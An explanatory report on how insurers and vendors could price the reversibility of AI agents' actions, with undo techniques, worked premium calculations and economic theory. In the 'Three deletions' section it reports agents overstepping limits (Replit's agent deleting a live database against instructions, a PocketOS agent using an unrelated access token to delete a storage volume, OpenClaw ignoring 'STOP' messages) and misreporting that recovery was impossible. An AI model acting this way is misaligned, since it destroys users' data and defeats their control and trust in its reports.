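# Pricing recoverability in insurance and contracts for autonomous software agents

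## What does it mean to price an agent by how recoverable its actions are?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions in other software with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to answer customers, edit records, issue refunds and write code. When an agent makes a mistake, somebody bears the cost, and insurers and software vendors are still working out what to charge to cover it. One proposal is to make the charge depend on how far people can reverse the agent's actions.

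Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent confuses two customers with the same surname and overwrites one customer's record with the other's details. A technician can restore the old record from the previous night's backup. But if the same mistake leads the agent to email one customer's address and order history to the other, the retailer can't undo the disclosure once the recipient has read the message. It can only apologise, ask the recipient to delete the email and offer compensation.

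European data-protection regulators already put these errors in different categories. In the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021), an accidental alteration of personal data is an "integrity breach" and an accidental disclosure is a "confidentiality breach". In one of the Board's examples, an attacker encrypts a fictitious manufacturer's files for ransom, and the company restores them all from a backup within a few hours. The Board found only minor consequences for the people concerned, partly because logs showed that no data had left the company, which a backup could not have reversed. A law-firm commentary on JD Supra concluded that a good backup can determine whether a company has to notify its regulator after a ransomware attack.

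Misdirected emails are a common type of reported incident. They accounted for 21% of the incidents that organisations reported to the UK regulator in the last quarter of 2024, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). A year later, they were the most common type among 61 reported breaches in Guernsey, according to *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025* by the ODPA, the island's regulator. These figures cover organisations in general and don't measure how often agents misdirect emails.

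The proposal is that whoever covers the retailer's losses should charge less, or offer wider cover for the same price, when the agent's likely mistakes resemble the overwritten record, and charge more when they resemble the email. Its supporters hope the higher price will also give the retailer or its supplier a reason to change the agent's design, for instance by holding each outgoing message for ten minutes while a second check runs.

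### Recoverability, reliability and reach

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives one workable definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. For pricing purposes, an action is one call to such a tool that may change something outside the agent. An agent's trace is the ordered log of its actions and messages during a task. The retailer's trace would show a search by surname, the wrong record coming back, and then the write or the email. Without the trace, an insurer has little more than the retailer's account of what happened.

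Recoverability is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can regain the state that existed before a harmful action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, the party making the repair already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. The overwritten record meets all three if the technician acts quickly. If a courier has already taken a parcel to the wrong address, the third condition fails, even though the database ends up correct. The undo window is the period in which a repair still works, and for the email it closes almost as soon as the message is sent.

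When the earlier state can't be restored exactly, a compensating action, such as a refund after a wrong charge, may offset the original one without erasing it. Whether it offsets enough depends on the original action's effects in the world, not on which command ran. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool call that someone cancels after the agent has copied the data, which leaves the copies in place. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) likewise separates resetting an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect such as a payment that has already gone through. An insurer cares mostly about the last of these. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers offer any rollback.

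Reliability is different from recoverability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines reliability as whether a system performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions, and lists recoverability as one of several things to measure as part of reliability engineering. For pricing, it helps to use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean how rarely the agent errs. In that sense, the retailer's agent was equally unreliable at two o'clock and at three.

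Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give a reason to consider the frequency of an agent's errors separately from their consequences. They break reliability down into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the breach is. They leave this score out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% would still have a respectable average. If agents keep making errors at about the present rate, losses will depend heavily on how much harm each error does.

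Part of that cost depends on reach, or how much a single error affects, which security engineers call blast radius. An agent that overwrites 50,000 records makes an error with enormous reach, but a technician may be able to reverse it overnight, whereas the misdirected email has tiny reach and no remedy. Waghmare and Sufi warn against inferring severity from reversibility, because an action that someone can compensate for may do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

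The model of agent risk in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores each action by multiplying its irreversibility by a weighted sum of other factors, including reach. A fully reversible action therefore scores zero, however wide its reach. This works for an agent that only reads files. It fits the 50,000 records less well, because the shop may lose a night's sales if it has to close while the technician restores them.

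Recoverability also depends more on the deployment than on the model. Xu and colleagues observe that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and costly in a customer's live system. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on how to hand tasks to agents, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call for much stricter controls on sending an external email than on drafting one. The model writes the same text either way, but the system around it determines whether the message is sent, and the people who build that system can change that.

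### How insurance and service contracts pay for mistakes

A company that buys insurance pays a fixed premium, and the insurer covers losses that may or may not occur. To set the premium, the insurer starts with the expected loss, which is how often losses occur multiplied by how much each one costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer's agent causes one serious error every two years and that each costs $40,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year.

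An insurer that charged only the expected loss would go out of business, because it also has to pay staff, make a profit, and hold capital against years in which many customers claim at once. The amount it adds for these purposes is called the loading. Xu and colleagues split the loading into a percentage of the expected loss and a charge that rises with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Under that formula, two agents with the same expected loss can carry different premiums if one of them occasionally does something disastrous.

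The insurer rarely pays the whole of a loss. The policyholder first pays the deductible, and the insurer then pays the rest up to a limit. With a deductible of $5,000 and a limit of $100,000, a $40,000 error costs the insurer $35,000. A $250,000 error costs it $100,000 and leaves the retailer with $150,000. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the deductible as also a control on moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care because somebody else will pay. The insurer would probably never hear about the overwritten record, because an hour of a technician's time costs far less than $5,000. Being able to undo an action matters to an insurer chiefly when it makes a large claim small or prevents it altogether.

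Policies also distinguish between losses to the policyholder and harm to others. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as damage to its data or an interruption to its business. Third-party cover pays for harm to others for which the policyholder is liable. For cyber policies, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lists third-party cover as including payments to affected consumers, settlements, and the costs of litigation and of responding to regulators. The retailer's two errors roughly fit these two categories. Restoring a record is a first-party expense, and the email leads to a third-party claim if the customer complains or sues. A backup can greatly reduce first-party losses but does much less to reduce third-party claims, so a recoverability discount that ignored the distinction would lower the price of third-party cover without a matching reduction in risk.

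The retailer probably bought its agent from a vendor, and their contract divides the cost of a mistake before any insurer is involved. Xu and colleagues note that providers often disclaim consequential damages, the losses a failure causes beyond the price of the service, such as lost sales. If the vendor has done so, the retailer bears those losses and turns to its own insurer.

A contract can also oblige the vendor to carry out the repair, which an insurance payment cannot do. Many service contracts contain a service-level agreement (SLA), which sets measurable targets and states what the vendor owes for missing them. One target could be to restore, within four hours, any record the agent has damaged. The contract binds the vendor, which designed the agent, whereas the retailer's insurance policy binds only the retailer and its insurer.

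### Where the price could appear

The most obvious way to price recoverability is through the premium. Trout and colleagues, a group of insurers, brokers and AI researchers, sketch a formula that multiplies the severity of incidents by their probability and by how heavily the customer uses the agent, then adjusts for the sector, the design of the system and the risk that one cause produces many claims at once. Reliability would affect the probability. Recoverability could affect the severity, if the insurer had data on repair costs, or the adjustment for design. That adjustment, which insurers call feature rating, raises or lowers the premium according to the system's safeguards, even where nobody can say exactly how much each one saves. Trout and colleagues also say underwriters should ask applicants for evidence that they can roll back changes.

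The corresponding author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with a commercial interest in the idea. When AIUC launched, Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that it planned to price policies by how safe an agent was, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. Airbags limit the injury from a crash, but a safety audit of an agent may concentrate on preventing failures, so a price based on safety in general need not reflect how recoverable the agent's actions are.

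A vendor can also price recoverability through its contract terms. It might accept liability up to $1 million for damage to records that it backs up, and up to one month's fees for messages that its agent sends to outsiders. It might also pay the retailer a credit whenever a restoration misses its deadline. The retailer would then get more protection on reversible actions than on irreversible ones, although the invoice would show no separate charge for recoverability.

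The third possibility is to charge a fee or take a deposit each time the agent attempts an action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the system should charge a "risk toll" for every action with an outside effect, and otherwise block the action, replace it with a safer default or pass it to a human. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes similar software in which each action draws on a fixed reserve of capital until the reserve runs out. Its examples of actions that the system cannot reverse on its own are refunds, payments and legal emails. With a deposit, a third party would hold the money in escrow and return it once the undo window had closed without a complaint.

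These arrangements differ in how closely the price can follow what the agent does. An insurer bases an annual premium on an estimate of the agent's behaviour over the year, so unless the insurer measures usage, the retailer pays the same whether the agent sends ten emails or ten thousand. A toll applies to each email, but somebody has to set it in the fraction of a second before the agent sends the email, which is much harder to get right.

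### Two questions

Such pricing is feasible only if an insurer can judge in advance how recoverable a customer's deployment is, and if making that judgement costs less than it saves. James Li, an actuary, argues in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (2026) that how to price agents remains unsettled because their audit trails are thin and the same agent may behave differently from one run to the next. Xu and colleagues tested their model largely on a simulated portfolio and recorded coding sessions because there is no history of settled claims for agents yet.

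It is also unclear how much irreversible risk there is to price. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and judged only 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic's own model made those classifications, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where earlier versions are routinely saved, so the share may be higher in customer service or finance. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how often irreversible actions occur, not how much money they lose. If they cause most of the losses, an insurer needs to know a great deal about them and can ignore the rest.

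The other question is whether the price would change how developers build agents. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". For recoverability, the incentive has to reach someone who can act on it. If the retailer receives the discount but the vendor pays to build the undo function, the vendor will build it only if customers ask for it or pay for it. The discount also has to be worth more than the inconvenience. A ten-minute hold on outgoing mail delays every correct message to catch the occasional wrong one, and a retailer that saves a few hundred dollars a year on its premium may reasonably leave the hold off.

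## Which agent actions can be undone, and at what cost?

Methods for reversing an agent's mistake differ in what they recover and what they lose. Restoring last night's backup recovers a customer's record but discards today's genuine orders, whereas holding an email for ten minutes before sending it leaves time to cancel it and discards nothing else. An insurer that gives a discount for "rollback" would need to know which method the policyholder has.

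### How software undoes things

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. Copying a large database in full each time would be slow and expensive, so many storage systems use copy-on-write. When data changes, the system writes the new version in a new place and keeps the old one, so a snapshot only needs to point to the old versions. If the retailer has a 100-gigabyte database and 2 gigabytes change each day, 28 daily snapshots take about 56 extra gigabytes, whereas 28 full copies would take 2,800.

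If the system also keeps every change in order, an operator can return the database to any earlier moment, which engineers call point-in-time restore. Neon, a database company, explains how this works on Replit, a platform where people build and host apps with the help of a coding agent. When a user asks to see the app as it was three days ago, Neon creates a branch, a second version of the database that starts from that moment, without copying the data. Neon connects a temporary server to the branch, and Replit loads the code and the agent's memory from the same time. The user can then inspect the old version without changing the live one before deciding whether to go back.

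Rolling an app back to an earlier point discards every later change, including the good ones. It can also restore only part of the app. Replit's *Data recovery* warns that restoring the database doesn't restore the app's code, and restoring the code doesn't restore the database, so the user has to match the two. Neon recommends saving a database snapshot every time an agent modifies an app, so that each version of the code has data that fits it.

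How far back a customer can restore data depends largely on what it pays for. Replit keeps 7 days of history for production databases on its Core plan and 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans. Railway, a hosting company, keeps each daily backup for 6 days, each weekly one for 27 and each monthly one for 89 (*Backups*). A Railway customer with only daily backups can lose up to a day's data, and if it notices an error after a week, it has no backup from before the error.

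Version control does a similar job for files, usually program code. Each time a programmer or an agent saves a commit, Git, the most common tool, records what changed. A programmer can later reverse that commit and keep the ones that followed, unless the later commits altered the same lines. Text takes up little space, so the history costs almost nothing to keep. But it covers only the files that people put into it. If code emails the wrong customers, reverting the code prevents further emails but doesn't recall those already sent. Some Git commands, such as a forced push, can also overwrite the shared history.

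Soft deletion hides an item when someone deletes it and erases it later. Gmail users have 30 days to take a message out of the trash, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. In an organisation's account, an administrator can restore mail for another 25 days after it is permanently deleted, except for drafts and messages from the spam folder, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Restoring an item within the window takes seconds, and nothing is lost. The provider pays to store the deleted data, and keeping it can be awkward when a customer has asked a company to erase personal information. Soft deletion doesn't help if an agent overwrites a record instead of deleting it.

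A dry run shows what an action would change without making the change. *Insuring Every Action*, which sorts actions into seven classes, makes dry runs the safe default for changes to existing records. If the reviewer catches a mistake, nothing needs undoing, so the cost is mostly the reviewer's time. But a reviewer who approves 200 changes a day may stop reading them.

Delayed commit lets the agent do its work but postpones making the results permanent. *Cordon* (2026) applies it to a whole task. The system records the agent's reversible changes and puts outside effects, such as emails, in a queue. It then checks the queued effects together with the agent's authority and the origin of the data the agent used. If everything passes, the system makes the changes permanent and releases the approved effects. Checking the task as a whole can reveal an error that no single step would show, for instance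 that the retailer's agent looked up one customer and is about to write to another. Delayed commit adds delay, and an agent can't get an answer from an outside company while its question is still in the queue.

Some tasks run through several companies' systems, and no single operator can hold or restore all of them. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the "saga" for long transactions of this kind. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga breaks the transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating operation. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, normally in reverse order. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip. The agent can release the flight hold for a refund and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email.

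A saga therefore loses the fees, along with anything other people did in the meantime. Developers also have to write a compensation for every operation and keep it up to date. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation needs its own permissions and can itself fail. Sometimes it is unclear whether there is anything to compensate. If the connection drops while the retailer's agent is requesting a refund, the refund may or may not have gone through, and repeating the request could pay the customer twice. The agent's own log can't show whether the refund went through unless the payment company also keeps a record that identifies repeated requests.

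### Four groups of actions

For pricing, it is more useful to sort actions by who can repair them than by which technique does the work.

| Group | Examples | What the repair needs | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoable inside one system | Overwriting a record that has a saved version; editing code; moving mail to the trash | Access to the earlier version | Loss of good changes made since that version |
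| Offset by a compensating action | Charging a card wrongly; booking the wrong hotel | A refund or a cancellation | Fees, and the effects of the delay |
| Recoverable only with another party's consent | Paying the wrong supplier; deleting data when only the hosting company has a copy | Someone outside the business who is able and willing to help | A long wait, or the whole loss if the other party refuses |
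| Not recoverable | Disclosing personal data; sending a message that the recipient has read; making a payment that the payment system treats as final | No repair exists | The whole harm, which the business can only apologise or pay for |

An action can move down the table as time passes. The retailer's misdirected email does so when the ten-minute hold ends and again when the recipient reads it. Agents have already made mistakes with outgoing messages. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* cites a Bloomberg report about Chris Boyd, a software engineer whose agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages after he gave it access to his iMessage account.

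*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that businesses class actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable when they write their policies, and require explicit authorisation for the non-compensable ones. This works only if people know beforehand what they could recover, and in three widely reported deletions they often did not know.

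### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). According to the agent's messages, recovery was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

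Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups with a one-click restore and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents (LatestLY, *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, 2025). Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so it may have taken more than one click. Lemkin told Fortune he should have challenged the agent's account.

The deletion at PocketOS, which sells booking software to car-rental firms, did much more damage. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent ran into a login problem on 24 April 2026 while working in the company's test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups, so both disappeared within nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could still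 reach was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway recovered the database that the agent had deleted, and the customer got all its data back, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog dated 29 April. Tom's Hardware also reported an apparently complete restoration. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whatever settings the customer chooses, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's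 dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. The agent used the interface meant for other programs, which deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour window there too.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, the agent called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". The data was recoverable, but the deletion was close to irreversible for PocketOS because neither Crane nor the agent could undo it, and recovery depended on a copy that only Railway controlled. Although the recovery was complete, it came too late for Saturday's customers.

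Summer Yue's case in February 2026 was probably the least serious of the three, though some reports made it sound the hardest to undo. Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the software compressed the earlier conversation to save space and dropped her instruction. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of four messages she sent the agent in three minutes, including "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

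Yue could probably have recovered all the emails her agent removed from her inbox, unless it also emptied the trash. The agent's commands in the screenshot contain the word "trash", and The Daily Star quotes it as later telling Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". The commands were for Gmail, which keeps trashed messages for 30 days and leaves archived messages in the account. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, nevertheless reported that Yue's agents had deleted her entire inbox, and Li called the deletion irreversible in an article for actuaries. Neither Willison nor The Daily Star reports whether Yue recovered the emails.

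Backups or retained copies survived in the Replit and PocketOS cases, and very likely in Yue's. The agents' accounts were unreliable. Replit's agent was plainly wrong, and the PocketOS agent was wrong about the final outcome, but OpenClaw described what it had done more accurately than some of the people who wrote about the incident. An agent that hasn't checked the storage provider's backups can only guess whether they exist. The wrong guesses in these cases were too pessimistic, and someone who believed them might have given up on data that was still there. An insurer should worry more about the opposite mistake, in which an agent deletes data because it wrongly assumes that a backup exists.

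### The same deletion in different settings

PocketOS got its data back because the deletion removed a whole volume, and Railway keeps a safety copy for such cases. Within weeks, another Railway customer asked for the same help after a database command destroyed all the tables holding a children's education business's bookings and financial records. The customer's forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), doesn't mention an agent. According to the reply, the safety copy didn't apply because the command had deleted only the volume's contents, and Railway couldn't reverse a single database command without backups that the customer had set up. The customer was left trying to reconstruct the data from the database's internal log of changes.

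A third Railway customer, denseflux, did blame an agent. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux wrote that the agent had mistakenly connected a new tool to the live database and overwritten its contents. The customer was on a cheap plan with backups disabled. Railway replied automatically that it doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions like this", and denseflux expected to spend hours or days retyping everything.

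All three customers lost a production database at the same hosting company. What they could recover depended on the level at which the damage occurred and on whether anyone had arranged a backup. A price based only on the command would not reflect either factor. For example, *Insuring Every Action* treats dropping a database table as irreversible, but the retailer could recover a dropped table for up to 28 days if it used Replit's Pro plan.

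The backup also has to work. Suppose two retailers' agents each delete the orders table. One retailer practised a full restore last month and is trading again in two hours. The other discovers that its nightly backup has been failing since March. Both appeared to have the same protection, which is why an insurer might ask for evidence of a restore drill. PocketOS had backups too, but they were inside the volume that the agent deleted.

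### Why late discovery costs more

Undo windows vary from minutes to months, and an error can go unnoticed for longer than any of them. Railway's 48-hour window would cover a deletion on Friday evening if someone noticed it by Sunday evening, but not if the staff found out on Monday morning. Someone would usually notice a missing database before then, but a wrong address in a customer's record may go unnoticed until a parcel fails to arrive.

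Repair also gets harder within the recovery window, because people keep working. Suppose the retailer takes 300 orders a day and finds the overwritten record after ten days. Restoring the whole database to its earlier state would erase the 3,000 orders taken since. A technician would instead have to open the old version separately, check that the customer hadn't changed any details since, and copy that customer's details across. If the retailer had sent two parcels to the wrong address in the meantime, it would have to recover or replace those as well.

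PocketOS ran into a form of this problem within a day. After Crane restored the three-month-old backup, PocketOS's database was missing customers who had joined since the backup was made, but the payment company still had their records and kept billing them. Crane expected reconciling the two systems to take weeks.

*Always-On Agents* suggests limiting the damage by linking each outside effect to the records that justified it, so that someone who finds a bad record can list the payments and messages that followed from it. The retailer could then see at once that the wrong address had led to two parcels and no refunds. The survey found no work that tests whether an agent can reverse such effects after its authority has lapsed. When an error is discovered late, the agent's access to the payment system could easily have expired before anyone asks it to fix the payment.

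### Undo systems built for agents

Researchers have begun to combine these techniques into software for agents. *GoEX* (2024) argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to vet the code beforehand, and proposes letting the agent act, with an undo function and limits on the possible damage. In 2025, the backup company Rubrik announced Agent Rewind, a commercial product that uses Rubrik's stored copies to reverse an agent's changes to data and applications. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole task as one unit, whose results become permanent only if they meet the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls them back or compensates for them.

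STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, is one of the few systems with a test result. It uses separate agents to detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair. *POLAR* (2026) describes how its undo works. The system saves a checkpoint before each attempt, and an undo agent records the actions taken. If the repair worsens a severity score for the whole service, the undo agent reverses those actions, starting with the most recent, until the service is back at the checkpoint.

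The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks for cloud operations. This suggests that undo can make an agent more effective as well as safer, since it can try a repair, reverse it and try another. But the figure measures successful repairs, and an insurer would also want to know what share of harmful actions STRATUS reversed and how long that took. STRATUS also works in favourable conditions, because a cloud operator controls most of what its agents touch. The retailer's agent sends emails and refunds to people outside the company, and a stack of past actions is much less useful for reversing those.

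SagaLLM applies the saga pattern to those outside effects and has a language model devise the compensating operations. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* argues that the model may pick the wrong operation or supply it with the wrong details. The undo then has its own error rate, and its errors may not be independent of the original mistake. An agent that has confused two customers with the same surname could well send the apology and the refund to the wrong one.

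*POLAR* criticizes both systems for a different reason, which is that nobody can inspect the recovery steps until after the agent has acted. It derives those steps beforehand from a structured description of the system's parts and how they relate. That would be more useful to an underwriter, who has to set a price before anything goes wrong. For PocketOS, a recovery plan written in advance might have shown that the only recent copy outside the volume belonged to Railway, and that nobody had agreed how quickly Railway would return it.

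## How does the ability to undo change a fair premium?

An underwriter who knows which of an agent's actions the customer can undo still has to turn that knowledge into a price. The simplest calculation gives each error two possible outcomes. Either someone catches and reverses it in time, and the business pays only for the repair, or nobody does, and the business bears the full loss. If r is the chance of a timely reversal, then:

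expected loss = errors per year × [r × recovery cost + (1 − r) × full loss]

In an invented example, the retailer's agent makes 10,000 changes a year, and 5 of them cause $40,000 of harm each. Without undo, r is zero and the expected loss is $200,000 a year. The retailer then installs an undo system that works nine times out of ten on four of the five errors and costs $2,000 in staff time per use. The system can't undo the fifth error, a misdirected email.

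Each of the four reachable errors now costs 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $40,000, or $5,800 on average. Together they cost $23,200, and the email still costs $40,000, so the expected loss falls to $63,200. Across all five errors, r is 0.72.

Most of the remaining loss comes from misdirected emails. Failed reversals account for another $16,000 and successful repairs for $7,200. The retailer would save more by extending undo to email than by perfecting its current undo system. If the current system never failed, the retailer would save a further $15,200 a year. A hold on outgoing mail that caught nine in ten misdirected emails would save $34,200, even if dealing with each one still cost $2,000.

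### What goes into r

The 90% success rate is the chance that someone notices the error before the undo window closes, multiplied by the chance that the restoration then works. If each is 95%, r for a reachable error is about 90%. A supplier can test the restoration in advance, but how quickly someone notices the error depends on the customer's staff.

Even the restoration is harder to measure than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit four versions of a text file and then tried to reverse the edit. Copying back the saved file worked every time if nobody had changed the file since, but it erased a colleague's work every time if the colleague had edited the file after the agent did. Removing only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

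A vendor that tested undo only on files left unchanged since the mistake could honestly report a success rate of 100%. For pricing, a reversal should count as a success only if it removes the mistake and keeps the good work done since, and the recovery cost should include the time of whoever resolves the conflicts. Waghmare and Sufi chose their cases to probe particular weaknesses, so their results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use.

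The formula also leaves out the cost of failed recovery attempts. Yin, Sarabi and Liu (2023), in *Deterrence, Backup, or Insurance*, model a company hit by ransomware that pays for a recovery attempt whether or not it succeeds. On that assumption, the retailer's expected loss rises by only $800, to $64,000. The correction matters more when recovery is expensive. The paper cites Atlanta, which refused to pay a $52,000 ransom and eventually spent $2.6 million rebuilding its systems. On average, an attempt is worth making only if it costs less than r times the full loss, a limit of $36,000 for each of the retailer's reachable errors.

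### Who keeps the saving

With the same $5,000 deductible as before, the insurer pays $35,000 for each error that nobody reverses and nothing towards a $2,000 repair. It expects to pay $175,000 a year for five errors without undo, and $49,000 for an average of 1.4 errors with it. If expenses and profit make up 35% of the premium, the fair premium is the expected payments divided by 0.65.

| Average per year | Without undo | With undo | Reduction |
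|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $63,200 | $136,800 |
| Part the insurer pays | $175,000 | $49,000 | $126,000 |
| Part the retailer pays | $25,000 | $14,200 | $10,800 |
| Fair premium | about $269,000 | about $75,000 | about $194,000 |

The premium falls by more than the losses do because the loading is a percentage of the premium. In practice, some of the insurer's expenses would stay the same, and checking the undo system would add new ones. If the loading stayed at its original $94,000, the premium would fall only to $143,000.

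If the insurer never asks about undo and keeps charging $269,000, the retailer keeps only $10,800 of the $136,800 that undo saves, and the insurer keeps the rest. Suppose the undo system costs $30,000 a year to run. The retailer would lose $19,200 a year by installing it, although the retailer and the insurer together would be $106,800 better off. With a premium of $75,000, the retailer would instead gain about $175,000, and this incentive to install undo is the main reason to price recoverability.

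Charging everyone the same premium also makes it harder to keep the customers with good undo. If half of an insurer's customers had this undo system and half had none, a single premium that covered the average cost would be about $172,000. The customers with undo would pay this premium for cover that returns an average of $49,000 a year. When low-risk customers leave because of such a price, economists call it adverse selection. As they left, the premium would have to rise towards $269,000 for those who stayed.

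An insurer that can't judge a customer's undo system could raise the deductible instead. With a deductible of $20,000 per error, the retailer would pay $100,000 a year without undo and $35,200 with it, so it would keep $64,800 of the saving even if the insurer ignored undo when setting the premium. But the retailer would carry more of the risk it wanted to insure.

### Does undo replace insurance?

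A firm that can repair most of its own losses may want less insurance. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) gave economists the standard terms for this problem, "self-insurance" for reducing the size of a loss and "self-protection" for reducing its probability. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) applied the terms to computer security, with backups as self-insurance and firewalls as self-protection. For agents, undo is mainly self-insurance, and making fewer errors is self-protection.

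Ehrlich and Becker concluded that self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, is a substitute for buying insurance, whereas self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, can complement it. The difference comes from the price of each dollar of cover. A summary by Healthcare Economist explains that if a loss has probability p, the fair price of an extra dollar after the loss is p/(1 − p), which the customer gives up when no loss occurs. That price is about 5.3 cents at a 5% probability and about 2 cents at 2%. Self-protection therefore makes cover cheaper, so the customer may buy more of it. Self-insurance reduces the amount of cover the customer needs without changing the price per dollar.

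The complementary effect depends on the insurer lowering the price when the risk falls. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, write that self-protection could be either a complement to insurance or a substitute for it, depending on whether insurers monitor it and reward it with lower premiums. They thought insurers were unlikely to do this for ordinary health insurance.

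Laboratory evidence supports the substitution effect. Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2020), in *Are insurance and self-insurance substitutes?*, found that raising the price of insurance pushed participants towards self-insurance and was likely to drive some out of the insurance market. A retailer with good undo might likewise choose a lower limit, accept a higher deductible or go without cover. Insurers may therefore struggle to attract the customers they most want, because those customers may have the least need for insurance. Making undo compulsory might not help. *On the uselessness of self-insurance clauses ?*, a theoretical paper, argues that clauses requiring self-insurance are at best useless and shrink the market when they force customers to self-insure more than they otherwise would.

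The retailer's insurer has to pass on the benefit of undo through the premium, because the retailer can't easily collect it by buying less cover. The policy reimburses actual losses, and the retailer still needs $35,000 of cover for each error that undo misses, without knowing in advance which errors those will be. According to *Substitution between insurance and self-insurance*, policyholders choose the same level of self-insurance whether or not the insurer can observe it, which seems to weaken the case for pricing undo. But this result makes sense if customers buy a fixed sum, payable when a loss occurs, because a customer who shrinks the loss can then buy a smaller sum and keep the benefit without telling the insurer.

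The deductible also makes undo work partly like self-protection from the insurer's point of view. A successful reversal costs less than $5,000, so it produces no claim. The insurer receives 1.4 claims a year instead of 5, each still for $35,000. If the premium falls to match, the retailer pays less to cover the remaining errors and has more reason to stay insured. Whether good undo drives customers away therefore depends partly on whether insurers lower premiums to reflect it.

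The value of an undo system also depends on how many errors the agent makes. Grossklags and colleagues report that Ehrlich and Becker found less incentive to self-insure against rare losses than to buy insurance, because they assumed that self-insurance costs the same however likely the loss is. The retailer's undo system fits that assumption fairly well, because most of its cost is the $30,000 a year needed to run it. At five harmful errors a year, the system saves $136,800. If a better agent made only one, with the same mix of reachable and unreachable errors, it would save $27,360, less than it costs to run. A fair premium for the same cover would fall roughly in proportion to the number of errors. As agents become more reliable, the financial case for undo may weaken, even though each reversal is worth as much as before.

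Insurance can also weaken the incentive to maintain the ability to undo damage. In the ransomware model of Yin and colleagues, insured companies cut backup effort much more than prevention effort, and in the numerical examples they almost abandoned backups. They did so even though the insurer's premium discount refunded nearly all the cost of their effort. But the modeled policy covered every loss in full, so a working backup saved the company nothing. With a deductible, the company would bear part of the loss and have some reason to keep backups.

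### Bad years

So far the premium has depended only on averages. The formula of Xu and colleagues adds the charge for bad years:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR

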